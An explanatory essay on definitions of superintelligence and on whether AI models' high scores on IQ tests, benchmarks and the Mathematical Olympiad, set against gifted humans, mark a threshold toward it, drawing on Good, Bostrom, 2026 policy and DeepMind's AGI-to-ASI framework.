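# Superintelligence, and whether outscoring genius-level adults on tests is a threshold toward it

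## What superintelligence means, and what a genius-level score is

Superintelligence is a hypothetical level of intellect far above that of humans. Mathematicians, computer scientists and philosophers have written about it since the 1960s, mostly as something that artificial intelligence (AI) might reach. AI models now match or beat the highest-scoring people on many tests designed for humans, and some writers conclude that superintelligence has arrived or is close. Others think the scores show much less than that, or doubt that there is a single threshold for superintelligence.

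The idea of superintelligence comes from speculation about what machines might do across the whole range of human thought, while a genius-level score comes from psychological testing, which ranks people against each other. Because the two use different measures, we can't tell from a test score alone how close a model is to superintelligence, even if it outscored nearly every adult.

### From the ultraintelligent machine to superintelligence

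The best-known early definition of superintelligence comes from the British statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The machine must outdo the cleverest person at each activity, so one that outdid every living mathematician but wrote worse novels than a good novelist would fail. Good added that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better ones, the start of what he called an "intelligence explosion".

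The philosopher Nick Bostrom did most to bring the word "superintelligence" into general use. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, used it for an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and named social skills, general wisdom and scientific creativity among those fields. Such an intellect could be a digital computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue, and it need not be conscious. Bostrom excluded companies and the scientific community. They can do things that no individual can, but he argued that they are not intellects and that in many fields they do much worse than one human brain, since nobody can, for example, hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

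Most people now quote a later version, from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. AISafety.info's *What is "superintelligence"?* gives it as any intellect that, in "virtually all domains of interest", "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans". This is the ordinary meaning of the word when a writer gives no other definition. It contains three conditions, and a high test score bears on each differently.

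The first is the margin, since the intellect must *greatly* exceed human performance. A model that narrowly beats the best human contestants in a mathematics competition has not greatly exceeded them. Bostrom did not quantify "greatly", so people who agree on every test result can still disagree about whether the margin is large enough.

Superintelligence also requires breadth. Chess programs have been stronger than any human player for many years and easily meet the condition about margin in chess, but they are not superintelligent because they can do nothing else. AISafety.info uses chess to make this point, and IEEE's *hyper intelligence*, a reference entry from the engineers' professional association, treats "virtually all" as the phrase that separates superintelligence from systems that beat people at a bounded set of tasks. The word "virtually" is also needed, because an adult who knows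 noughts and crosses already plays it perfectly and no intellect could do much better at it.

A battery of tests is also a bounded set of tasks, though a much larger one than chess. Success on it counts toward "virtually all domains" only to the extent that the tests represent the tasks they leave out. Written tests cover rather little of general wisdom and social skills, two of the three fields Bostrom listed in 1998.

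Bostrom's two definitions differ on the remaining condition, the comparison with humans. The 1998 version refers to the best human brains, while the 2014 version uses only the word "humans", which a reader could take to mean typical adults. A typical adult knows almost no organic chemistry, so a model with the knowledge of a good second-year student greatly exceeds the typical adult in that domain while remaining far behind any working chemist. Good's definition and Bostrom's earlier one both support the stricter reading, and some writers set the threshold well above any single person.

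The definition does not require a machine. AISafety.info notes that a human would also count if technology raised their intelligence far enough. In practice, nearly all of the discussion is about AI.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI with roughly human-level ability across most cognitive tasks, which is a lower bar than superintelligence. Writers disagree about which human and which tasks to use for the comparison. One strict definition, discussed in the notes of the *Superintelligence Reading Group*, which worked through Bostrom's book online, requires the AI to be at least as good as a person at every mental skill. Machines acquire skills unevenly, so the first one to meet that standard at its weakest skill will probably be far better than people at many others, and observers might well think it "very super-human". On that definition, AGI and superintelligence could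 arrive quite close together. AGI might come much earlier on a looser definition that lets strengths make up for weaknesses.

### How an IQ score works

An intelligence quotient, or IQ, is a number that represents how a person's test performance ranks against other people's. The test's publisher first gives the test to a sample of people called the norm group. Later takers receive a raw score, typically the number of questions they answered correctly, and the publisher's tables show where that score would have ranked among norm-group members of about the same age. The publisher then converts the rank to a position on a bell curve (the normal distribution) with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. The standard deviation measures spread, and on a bell curve about two-thirds of people lie within one standard deviation of the mean.

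As a formula,

IQ = 100 + 15 × *z*,

where *z* is the number of standard deviations above the mean at which the bell curve has the same share of people below it as the taker outranked. Someone who outranked 84% of the norm group has a *z* of about 1, and so an IQ of 115. Someone exactly in the middle has a *z* of 0 and an IQ of 100.

The same curve gives the rarity of any score. The share of people at or above a score is the area under the curve to the right of it:

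| IQ | Standard deviations above the mean | Share at or above | Rarity | Expected number among a million people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 115 | 1 | 15.9% | about 1 in 6 | 158,700 |
| 130 | 2 | 2.28% | about 1 in 44 | 22,750 |
| 145 | 3 | 0.135% | about 1 in 741 | 1,350 |
| 160 | 4 | 0.0032% | about 1 in 31,600 | 32 |

Scores become rarer at an increasing rate as they rise. A score of 130 is about seven times rarer than 115, 145 is about seventeen times rarer than 130, and 160 is more than forty times rarer than 145. Small errors at the top can therefore greatly change how rare a score appears. A person's score can easily shift by five points between sittings, and while 130 is a 1-in-44 score, 125 is about 1 in 21 and 135 about 1 in 102.

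The top of the scale is also based on very few people. A norm group of 2,000 would probably include about 45 people at 130 or above, two or three at 145 or above, and nobody at 160. Finding one person at 160 would take about sixteen such groups on average. A score of 160 is therefore largely an extrapolation that assumes the bell curve keeps its shape far out in the tail, where the publisher has almost no data to check it.

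An IQ is a rank, so it gives the order in which people come but little information about the distance between them. A person with an IQ of 150 is not 50% more intelligent than a person with an IQ of 100, just as finishing first in a race rather than second doesn't make a runner twice as fast. The runners' times would show how far apart they were, but an IQ test has no equivalent measurement. This makes it hard to infer superintelligence from test scores, because Bostrom's condition about margin concerns distance. A model that scored 160 would have outranked nearly everyone, but we could not tell from the score how much better it was.

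### Where "genius" begins

There is no agreed score at which genius begins. Press reports often use the word for an IQ of 130, which about 1 person in 44 reaches. Mensa, the society for people with high test scores, has almost the same cutoff, admitting the top 2%, but does not require its members to be geniuses.

In 1916 the American psychologist Lewis Terman, who adapted a French intelligence test into the Stanford-Binet, used a higher cutoff, labelling scores above 140 "near" genius or genius. He calculated scores from the ratio of a child's mental age to actual age, so they do not correspond exactly to modern scores. On the modern scale, about 1 person in 261 reaches 140. Other people set the cutoff at 145 or 160, and many reserve the word "genius" for work of lasting importance rather than any test score.

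About 700 times as many people meet a genius cutoff of 130 as meet one of 160, so a headline that an AI has reached "genius level" could mean that it outranks 97.7% of people or all but about one in thirty thousand. The IQ figure alone does not always show how rare a score is, because a few tests use a different standard deviation. On a scale with a standard deviation of 24, the rank that normally earns 130 earns 148. Rarity is therefore a safer guide than the IQ figure or the word "genius".

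Arguments about AI often refer to the *general factor*, or *g*, a statistical factor that captures how far scores on different mental tests rise and fall together. People who do well at vocabulary also tend to do well at puzzles and arithmetic, so a single IQ score can be informative about a person's abilities in general.

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to score and compare AI models. The score is usually the percentage of tasks the model got right. There is no norm group, so a score of 80% doesn't show how the model ranks against people until people have done the same tasks.

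The *ceiling* of a test is the highest score it can report. Widely used adult IQ tests stop at around 160, and a benchmark stops at 100%. Two takers who answer every question correctly get the same score, even if only one of them could have answered much harder questions.

### The official use of the word in 2026

"Superintelligence" has recently been used much more loosely in the United States. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump issued an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), directing federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in their correspondence, websites, reports and other non-statutory documents.

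According to the law firm Wiley Rein's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026), the order keeps the existing statutory definition of "artificial intelligence", which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans have set. Federal law still covers the same technologies unless Congress amends the statutes. In *AI by any other name?*, the lawyer Jennifer Dickey (2026) describes the immediate change as linguistic and notes that the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a legal definition of the new term.

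The White House's stated reasons concern advanced systems. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, reports the order's claim that frontier systems, the most advanced of the day, now go well beyond copying or automating separate pieces of human thought. But the definition does not distinguish a frontier system from an email filter that predicts which messages are spam.

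Usage has been inconsistent since. Giella found that the State Department's page on Pax Silica, an initiative on the AI supply chain, first describes it as an effort on "Super Intelligence" but later uses "AI". California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep the old term. Ted Lieu, a Democratic member of the House of Representatives, predicted that Congress would use "SI" only for frontier language models at or near superintelligence.

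Other politicians use the word for something in between. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, defines "artificial superintelligence" to include any AI system that can match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, as well as any system capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity. Matching people across a broad range is roughly what many writers mean by AGI. Bostrom's definition requires more, since a system must exceed human performance by a great margin in nearly every domain.

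The federal usage doesn't help in deciding what a high test score shows. If every system that makes predictions or recommendations is a Super Intelligence, then superintelligence arrived decades ago with the first spam filters, and a model's rank among human test-takers is irrelevant to whether it qualifies. The question of whether outscoring the most gifted adults brings a system closer to superintelligence arises only under a definition that a system can fail to meet, such as Bostrom's.

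## The case that models have already passed the smartest people

Some people think that AI is already smarter than the smartest humans, and that this makes it superintelligent. When they argue from test scores, the argument has four steps:

1. AI models outscore nearly all people on tests of reasoning.
2. Tests of reasoning track intelligence.
3. The best models are therefore more intelligent than even the smartest people.
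4. An intellect beyond the smartest people is superintelligent, so superintelligence is here.

Step 2 has strong support for people. In the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Richard Haier*, the intelligence researcher says that almost everyone in the field works with the general factor, which makes a single test score informative about a person. Supporters of the argument ask why a score should count for less when a machine takes the test. They argue that people would call a ten-year-old who solved every puzzle gifted without first needing a theory of how the child did it.

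The argument still depends on three inferences. The first is that a model with a gifted person's score has the gifted person's ability. The second is that its ability in the tested skills extends to virtually all skills. The third is that being "above one genius" means being "greatly above", as Bostrom's definition requires.

### Scores on the Mensa Norway test

Many of the headlines about AI and IQ come from TrackingAI, a website run by Maxim Lott that gives AI models Mensa Norway's free online IQ test. The test has 35 visual puzzles and a 25-minute limit. Each puzzle is a grid of nine boxes with one left empty, and the taker picks the shape that completes the pattern. Each right answer earns one point, with no penalty for wrong answers.

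Lott published a first ranking in March 2024. In *AIs ranked by IQ AI passes 100 IQ for first time*, he recalls that OpenAI's GPT-4 was "unscoreable" until he described the puzzles to it in words. With these descriptions, GPT-4 averaged 13 right answers, an IQ of 85 according to Best of AI's summary (2024). Random guessing among six options would get about six right. Claude 3, which Anthropic had released the day before, became the first model to pass an IQ of 100.

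Scores then rose quickly. Later in 2024, OpenAI's o1 got 25 of the 35 puzzles right, which put it ahead of nine people in ten, according to The Deep Dive's *OpenAI's Latest Chatbot Aces IQ Test*. CryptoSlate's *OpenAI's o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test* reports that the company's o3 averaged 136 over seven runs in April 2025. Analytics Vidhya's *IQ of AI* lists GPT-5.2 Pro at 147 soon after its release in December 2025, and CryptoSlate's *GPT-5.4 Pro jumps to 150 IQ on MESNA Norway test* reports that its successor scored 150 in April 2026.

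Mensa Norway states that its test's results run from 85 to 145, so the test cannot give either of the last two scores. TrackingAI reports averages over several runs, but an average of scores capped at 145 cannot exceed 145, so somebody must have extended the scale. Voronoi's *Ranked The Smartest AI Models in 2026*, which also uses TrackingAI's data, shows Grok-4.20 Expert Mode, from Elon Musk's xAI, and the vision version of GPT-5.4 Pro tied at the top with 145. Because 145 is the test's maximum score, the tie does not show that the two models are equally able.

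The scale is also coarse. If 13 right answers give a score of 85 and all 35 give 145, each extra puzzle adds nearly three IQ points on average. Near the top, solving one more puzzle moves a model from a score that about 1 person in 390 reaches to a score that 1 in 741 reaches.

A score at the ceiling is impressive, but it does not establish step 3. In a country of 340 million people, about 460,000 would be expected to score 145 or more. Even if we accept the score of 150, which *What is the Highest Possible IQ?* puts at 1 person in 2,331, about 146,000 people would match it. The test can place a model in this group, but it has no harder puzzles to show whether the model is better than everyone else in it.

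Forecasts based on these scores also fail to account for the test's ceiling. Jaš (2025), in *IQ Progression of Large Language Models*, fitted straight lines to TrackingAI's results from May 2024 to September 2025, a period in which the leading score on the Mensa test rose from about 80 to about 140. Extending the line gave a score of about 170 by September 2026, 25 points above the test's maximum. On TrackingAI's private questions, which are unlikely to have been in the models' training data, the leading score in September 2025 was about 125.

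### An IQ worked out from benchmarks

The engineer Ryan Shea built a site called AI IQ that covers much more than visual puzzles. VentureBeat described its method in May 2026. The site takes 12 benchmarks and sorts them into four areas: abstract reasoning, mathematics, programming and academic knowledge. For each benchmark, a curve converts the model's result into an IQ. Benchmarks that are easier, or whose questions may have leaked into training data, have lower ceilings, so that a model can't earn a high IQ from them. The final figure is the plain average of the four areas:

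IQ = ¼ (IQ abstract + IQ mathematics + IQ programming + IQ academic).

In mid-May 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the highest score, about 136. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scored about 132, and GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro each scored about 131. The site put GPT-4-turbo, the leading model of October 2023, at roughly 75.

No norm group took the 12 benchmarks behind these IQ-like numbers, and the site calibrates its curves by hand. GPT-5.5's 136 is therefore an estimate of how intelligent a person would have to be to do as well, and other people could reasonably draw the curves differently. For some benchmarks, the right curve is hard to determine. Humanity's Last Exam, one of the three academic benchmarks, contains specialist questions from many disciplines, and a brilliant physicist would fail most of those outside physics. A model that answers half the questions has done something no individual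 does, but much of what it has shown is knowledge, and there is no obvious way to convert that into a rank on the bell curve.

Taking a plain average of the scores in the four areas probably understates the models' performance. Few people are outstanding in four different areas, so averaging 136 across all four is rarer than scoring 136 in one. Publishers of IQ tests adjust for this when they combine subtests. If the four areas correlated at 0.6 among people, for example, the average would have a standard deviation of about 12.5 instead of 15, and a publisher would convert an average of 136 to about 143.

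With or without that correction, AI IQ put the best models of spring 2026 in the top 1% of people, as TrackingAI did, but neither site put them above the smartest people. Developers have released stronger models since then, but we can learn little about how much stronger they are from a test with a ceiling of 145.

### An IQ worked out from the Mathematical Olympiad

Competitions can distinguish between people whom IQ tests cannot tell apart. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is an annual contest for national teams of school students, who each attempt six very hard problems for a maximum of 42 points. In July 2026, AI systems from two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, achieved perfect scores, AFP reported in *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. Seven of the 666 human contestants also had perfect scores, according to NDTV's *AI Just Solved One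 Of World's Toughest School Math Test Perfectly*.

A calculation that circulated online in 2026 turns such results into IQs. Since an IQ is only a rank on a bell curve, the calculation leaves aside what intelligence is and counts how many people can do what the machine did. About 4.1 million Americans are born each year and six students make the US team, so team members are about 1 in 680,000. On a bell curve, that share of people lies more than 4.68 standard deviations above the mean, and 100 + 15 × 4.68 is about 170. Americans achieve a perfect score about once every two years, or 1 in 8 million, which converts to 177. The same method gives a "Math-IQ" for every level of the contest:

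| Level reached | Americans per year | Rarity | "Math-IQ" | First AI to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qualifying for the American Invitational Mathematics Examination | about 7,000 | 1 in 600 | 144 | OpenAI's o1 (2024) |
| Member of the US Olympiad team | 6 | 1 in 680,000 | 170 | Google DeepMind's AlphaProof (2024) |
| Olympiad gold medal | about 5 | 1 in 820,000 | 171 | Google's Gemini Deep Think (2025) |
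| Perfect Olympiad score | about 0.5 | 1 in 8 million | 177 | Huawei's and Xiaohongshu's systems (2026) |

The arithmetic is correct, and if the conversion is sound, only about 40 people in the United States are comparable to the 2026 systems. That group is much closer to "the smartest people" than any group the Mensa test can identify. The systems would almost reach I. J. Good's standard, the cleverest person at each activity, for this one activity.

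The calculation treats every American born in a given year who didn't make the team as having tried and failed, but most of them never heard of the contest or never trained for it. Suppose that for every student on the team, nine others would have made it with the same coaching and interest. The rarity then falls to 1 in 68,000 and the "Math-IQ" from 170 to 163. With 99 others, the "Math-IQ" falls to 154. Because the bell curve is so thin at that height, even a hundredfold error in the count changes the IQ figure rather little, which makes the figure look more reliable than the count it is based on.

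A second problem with the count raises the estimate rather than lowering it. Students from about four school years compete for the same six places, so each summer's team is six out of some 16 million teenagers, or 1 in 2.7 million, which gives a "Math-IQ" of 174. Dividing by a single birth year is more defensible than it looks, since each year group gets about six places over its whole time at school. But some students make the team more than once, so fewer than six people from each year group ever do, which makes 170 slightly too low. I would not put much weight on any of these adjustments, but they show that "1 in 680,000" depends on which students we count as candidates for the team.

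Ordinary IQ tests can't be used to check the result of 170, because they stop at 160. Publishers have little data even on scores in the 150s. Of the 2,200 children in the norm group of the Wechsler test for children, only 16 reached 150 on any of its composite scores, according to RIOT IQ's *What does an IQ of 165 mean*.

Psychologists ran into trouble when they applied the same conversion to a person. The mathematician Terence Tao scored 760 out of 800 on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university admissions test, at age eight. PsyPost's *What is the highest IQ ever recorded* reports that researchers estimated his IQ at 220 to 230 from the rarity of that result. On the modern scale, an IQ of 220 corresponds to 1 person in 1.6 quadrillion, more than ten thousand times the number of people who have ever lived, so it can't be anyone's actual rank.

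Even if we accept 177 as a rank in contest mathematics, it is not a rank in intelligence. When the IBM computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, it outranked all 5.9 billion people alive, which the same method converts to a "Chess-IQ" of 194. Nobody thinks that Deep Blue was more intelligent than Tao. Even among people, someone with a rare level of one skill usually has a less rare level of general ability. If contest results correlated at 0.7 with general ability, a typical member of the Olympiad team would be 0.7 × 4.68, or about 3.3, standard deviations above the mean in general ability, which is an IQ of 149. We do not know what the correlation is for a machine, or whether there is one.

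The rarity method also has a ceiling. With about 8 billion people alive, the best person in the world at anything gets about 195, and so does any machine that is better, whether slightly or vastly. At the Olympiad, the two AI systems tied with seven teenagers on a contest with a maximum score of 42. The systems may well have been capable of much harder problems, as AI's later proofs of open conjectures suggest, but the contest couldn't measure that.

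### Comparisons made without a test

Some of the boldest claims rest on experience with the models. In November 2026, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a conference in Abu Dhabi that AI was mostly not as smart as the smartest scientists at the start of the year, but added, "And now it's mostly smarter than them." Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Crows That AI Is Now Smarter Than the Brightest Human*, treats this as marketing and recalls that OpenAI was mocked when it advertised GPT-5 as having PhD-level intelligence in 2025. Altman does have a commercial interest in the claim, and its significance depends heavily on which parts of a scientist's work "mostly" excludes.

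In *Maybe Intelligence Ain't All That*, the investor Clifford Sosin suggests that readers talk to Anthropic's model Fable 5 for an hour, then to their ten smartest friends, and ask which is smarter. He expects the model to win, and says that superintelligence has arrived and turned out to be "kind of incremental". According to dsebastien's *The limit of intelligence is contact with reality*, Sosin thinks this is because reasoning fills the space between known facts but cannot replace experiments in fields such as biology.

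The comparison is fair in some respects, because an hour of open conversation covers things that no puzzle test does. But for somebody who knows 500 people, the ten smartest are the top 2%, which is Mensa's entry requirement and far below the best human minds. An hour of talk also favours wide knowledge and fluency, and would reveal little about whether either party could run an experiment for six months or notice a mistake in its own plan.

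Experts' detailed comparisons of models' work with their own are more informative. In *AI is Now Smarter than Me*, the programmer George Hotz (geohot, 2026) lists three things that models now do better than he does. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra often writes better short pieces of code. When Hotz gave several models a programming assignment, it was the only one to pass every hidden test, and its code was a third as long as that of three rivals. A Google model, Gemini Neon, writes better low-level programs for graphics chips. Anthropic's Fable 5.2, directing a group of other models, built a server that performed better than one he could have built, "at least with any sort of time control".

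All three are programming tasks, and Hotz does not say the models beat him at anything else. Pesce (2026), in *Relative Superintelligence*, would call this "relative" superintelligence, meaning superhuman ability within a domain, as opposed to "actual" superintelligence, which is superhuman in all domains. Pesce thinks only the relative kind is certainly here. People can use his distinction to claim a good deal for current AI without generalizing from tested skills to all skills, but they are then claiming less than Bostrom's definition requires.

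### Human-level reasoning at a computer's speed

Hotz's remark about time control points to a different argument, which the economist Noah Smith makes in *Superintelligence is already here, today*, an early 2026 essay that Asia Times reprinted. This argument does not require models to reason better than the smartest people.

Smith begins by noting that computers could calculate and remember far beyond any human before language models existed. In the 1970s, mathematicians used one to prove the four-colour theorem by checking more cases than people could. He thinks most people a century ago would have counted calculation and memory as part of intelligence. Once machines had these abilities, people kept the word "intelligence" for what machines still lacked, such as language, concepts and pattern recognition.

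AI models have now acquired those abilities too, which Smith judges to be at roughly human level. Because they run on computers, they also keep the old advantages. An AI can read a whole scientific literature in minutes and extract many of its main conclusions. It can be expert in every subject at once, while a person manages one or two, and it does not need to sleep. Smith concludes that ordinary human reasoning, combined with a computer's speed, memory and breadth, already makes a superhuman intellect, and that language models may have supplied only the "last mile".

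This avoids much of the trouble with test scores. Nobody has to show that a model would rank above Tao, because the margin comes from speed and memory, where it is enormous and easy to measure. One of Smith's examples connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory, where it proposed experiments, learned from the results and chose the next ones. Each round tested 6,000 combinations, while a human researcher might test 20 or 30 in a good month, so one round was worth about 20 years of such work. The cost of producing the protein fell by 40%. (Some of the credit for the speed belongs to the laboratory's robots.)

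Smith agrees that AI is still worse than people at some tasks, but argues that it can still be superintelligent. Chimpanzees have better working memory than humans, and his pet rabbit can tell sounds apart far better than he can. Nobody concludes from this that humans are not truly intelligent, and humans took over the planet without matching animals at everything.

The comparison with rabbits holds only if people's remaining advantages over models matter as little as a rabbit's advantage over people in hearing. A person with poor hearing can still run a country, but it is less clear that an intellect can do without judgement or the ability to keep learning from experience, because nearly every long task uses them.

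Smith's argument also depends on how many domains are like the protein experiment, where trying more combinations was exactly what the problem needed. A club chess player who thinks a thousand times faster than normal could examine many more moves in the same game, but may still miss an idea that a grandmaster sees at once. Speed improves results when trials are easy to run and answers are quick to check, and in those domains a fairly smart intellect that can work through many trials without tiring can beat a genius. Extra speed mostly produces more answers of the same quality if each trial takes years or nobody can tell a good answer from a bad one.

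Smith accepts that AI may never become much better than thoughtful people at everyday judgement, such as choosing where to have lunch, because people may already be close to the best possible. This weakens his argument less than it seems to, because Bostrom's definition requires AI to outperform people only in "virtually" all domains. An AI that merely equalled people at choosing lunch could still qualify as superintelligent.

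A more serious gap is long-term memory, which Smith lists among the things AI would need before it could take control of the Earth, along with permanent autonomy, capable robots and fully automated production of AI itself. He treats these as separate from whether AI is superintelligent. But long-term memory is a cognitive ability, and running a company or a research programme for ten years is a domain that people care about. An intellect that forgot its earlier decisions would do badly at it, however fast it could read.

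## The case that superintelligence begins far above any single person

Some researchers would not call an AI superintelligent even if it reasoned better than the cleverest person alive on every subject, because they compare machines with what people achieve together. No genius has designed an airliner alone, and even Einstein relied on other people's mathematics and measurements. On this view, even if test scores did show that an AI was smarter than any single person, it would not follow that the AI was superintelligent.

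### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, describes three forms that superintelligence could take, which differ in how the intellect outdoes people.

A *speed superintelligence* can do what a human mind can do, but much faster. At a thousand times human speed, it would do a year of human thinking in under nine hours. *Speed superintelligence*, Pablo's entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, compares it with "a typical human mind", so such a machine need not reason better than an ordinary adult. Noah Smith's argument that superintelligence already exists amounts to a claim that this form has arrived, but a machine without an ordinary person's long-term memory would not qualify.

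A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance "vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system" across many very general domains. Unlike Bostrom's 1998 paper, the book's definition includes groups, but its threshold is far above any group that now exists. Corporations therefore fall short, as AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* explains, although they are strong examples of collective intelligence. Bostrom illustrates the scale he has in mind with MegaEarth, an imaginary planet with our technology and a million times our population. If one in every 10 billion people is a Newton or an Einstein, MegaEarth has 700,000 of them alive at once.

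The threshold is set relative to the abilities of groups in the early twenty-first century. World population has grown at least a thousandfold since the Pleistocene, which ended about 12,000 years ago, and people have since invented writing and printing. By Pleistocene standards, humanity may already be close to a collective superintelligence.

Adding people may help less than MegaEarth suggests. In *Superintelligence 5*, an online discussion of Bostrom's chapter, one reader pointed out that Europce had under 200 million people in 1700 and still produced Newton. Using four lists of major advances, the same reader had found that the number of advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. Another reader replied that early scientists had taken the easy discoveries. The dispute matters for any definition that uses a group as its benchmark, because if a field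 of 20,000 people achieves only a little more than its best few hundred, outperforming the whole field is less of a feat than the headcount suggests.

Bostrom defines a *quality superintelligence* as a mind at least as fast as a human one and "vastly qualitatively smarter". He admits that the idea is murky, since nobody has met an intellect above the human range, so he explains it by analogy. Its thinking would have to be better than ours by at least as much as ours is better than that of elephants, dolphins or chimpanzees. Chimpanzees can't learn complex language even with intensive training, because they lack the brain structures it needs. People may similarly lack equally useful talents that a different kind of mind could have.

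Such a mind might solve problems that no number of ordinary people could. Bostrom expects these problems to have many interdependent parts and no intermediate steps that anyone can check separately, so a team can't divide up the work. For example, he doubts that a large group of hack writers could have produced the equal of *In Search of Lost Time*, which Proust wrote alone.

A human genius does not qualify as any of the three forms of superintelligence. The gap between Einstein and an average adult is small on a scale that starts with chimpanzees. Quality superintelligence begins beyond the human range, but an IQ score can only place a machine within it.

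Later in the book, Bostrom plots machine ability over time and marks three levels. The "human baseline" is a representative adult with the information and tools available in a developed country in 2014. The "civilization baseline" is the combined intellectual ability of all humanity at that date. "Strong superintelligence" is far above that, at a level "vastly greater than contemporary humanity's combined intellectual wherewithal". A machine could meet his ordinary definition of superintelligence well before it reached this last level, so he doesn't reserve the term for machines that outdo civilization.

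### The bar in *From AGI to ASI*

The most detailed version of the view comes from Google DeepMind's *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026). The paper uses "AGI" for a system at about the median human level on most cognitive tasks, and "ASI", artificial superintelligence, for one that outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. An earlier scale of AGI levels has a similar top level but compares the machine with individual experts.

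They describe the group as tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, using the technology, textbooks and education of 2010. An ASI reliably does better than this group in a tenth of the time or less.

The group's 20,000 members would put 200,000 years of expert work into the problem, or 5,000 forty-year careers. The machine would have to beat their result within about a year, and be able to do the same for nearly any other problem. The authors compare the group to a large corporation or an entire specialised research field.

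Genewein and colleagues chose groups as the standard partly because a developer can run millions of copies of a model at once, and it isn't obvious whether these are one intellect or millions. With a bar high enough for a collective, they don't have to settle this. They also allow for tasks on which committees do badly. The human result is the best that people could achieve, "whether that is via the best individual or an optimally-sized group", so on a task like writing a poem the machine has to beat the best poet.

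The fixed date is there because people become more capable as their tools improve. Without it, the bar would rise with every AI model that the experts could use. In the extreme case no machine could ever pass, since the group could first build a superintelligence and then give it the problem. Ten years with 2010 technology is too little for that. (In reality, the ten years from 2010 took the whole field of AI as far as GPT-3.)

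The authors also consider a stricter definition, which they call "human obsolescence". A system meets it if adding a large group of people makes virtually no difference to how well it performs:

score(system with people) ≈ score(system alone).

A machine could outperform 20,000 experts limited to 2010 technology and still do better with some of them helping to catch its mistakes. In chess, for some years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, a good player working with an engine could beat an engine playing alone. Genewein and colleagues set aside the definition of superintelligence as the point where people can add nothing to the machine's thinking, because it could wrongly suggest that people would then be obsolete. Somebody would still have to direct the machine toward results that people find worthwhile.

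Other writers compare machines with groups too, and the details greatly affect how demanding the comparison is. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025), which proposes a ladder of levels for AI agents, reserves the top level for systems that beat ensembles of experts in every family of tasks. It also requires them to keep improving themselves. The margin for each family is

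*m* = (*a* − *h*) / (*s* / √*n*),

where *a* and *h* are the average quality of the AI's and the experts' work, *s* is the standard deviation of the difference from task to task, and *n* is the number of tasks. A system passes if *m* is at least about 2.

This test checks whether the lead is real, but a real lead can be tiny. Suppose the AI is half a point better on a 100-point scale, and *s* is 10 points. On 100 tasks, *m* is 0.5 and the system fails. On 10,000 tasks, *m* is 5 and it passes with the same half-point lead. That lead is too small for the system to "greatly" exceed the experts, as Bostrom's definition requires.

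*Organizing Intelligence* (2026), an economic model of firms that employ both people and machines, calls an AI "supercompetent" if it is better than every human in every productive domain. A "superintelligent" AI must dominate the whole range of average abilities that an all-human firm could have, including the ability to coordinate. An AI that was better than everyone at every job but coordinated badly would be supercompetent but not superintelligent. Because the model averages the abilities of a firm's staff, no firm is better at anything than its best employee. In the DeepMind definition, by contrast, 20,000 people can do things together that none of them could do alone.

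### The Legg-Hutter measure

All these bars depend on how well people happen to perform. For a scale that doesn't, Genewein and colleagues turn to Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, who are also two of the DeepMind report's authors. Legg and Hutter define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and express this as a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ in E.

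- π (pi) is the agent, a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and chooses the next action. A person, a chess program or a language model can fill this role.
- μ (mu) is an environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward. Games, exams and jobs all fit this description.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
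- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight that the environment gets in the sum. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Υ(π) (upsilon) is the agent's score.

The sum needs weights because infinitely many environments cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that people should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. IQ tests rely on the same principle. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although the formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 gives the same four numbers and then 58. Examiners mark 10 as correct because the rule behind it is simpler.

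If there were only three environments, with complexities of 3, 5 and 10 bits, their weights would be 1/8, 1/32 and 1/1,024. A specialist that earned the full reward in the most complex one and nothing elsewhere would score about 0.001. A generalist that earned half the reward in all three would score about 0.079, some 80 times as much. Deep Blue likewise gets a very low score because it can only play chess, which is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many. Legg and Hutter argue that even a simple program that keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards would outscore it.

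Agents that act at random score low, and the highest score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that always takes the action with the highest expected reward. On this measure, superintelligence is a matter of degree, and any threshold for it has to come from outside the formula. Genewein and colleagues accept this and don't specify a score for AGI or ASI, requiring only a significant difference between the two.

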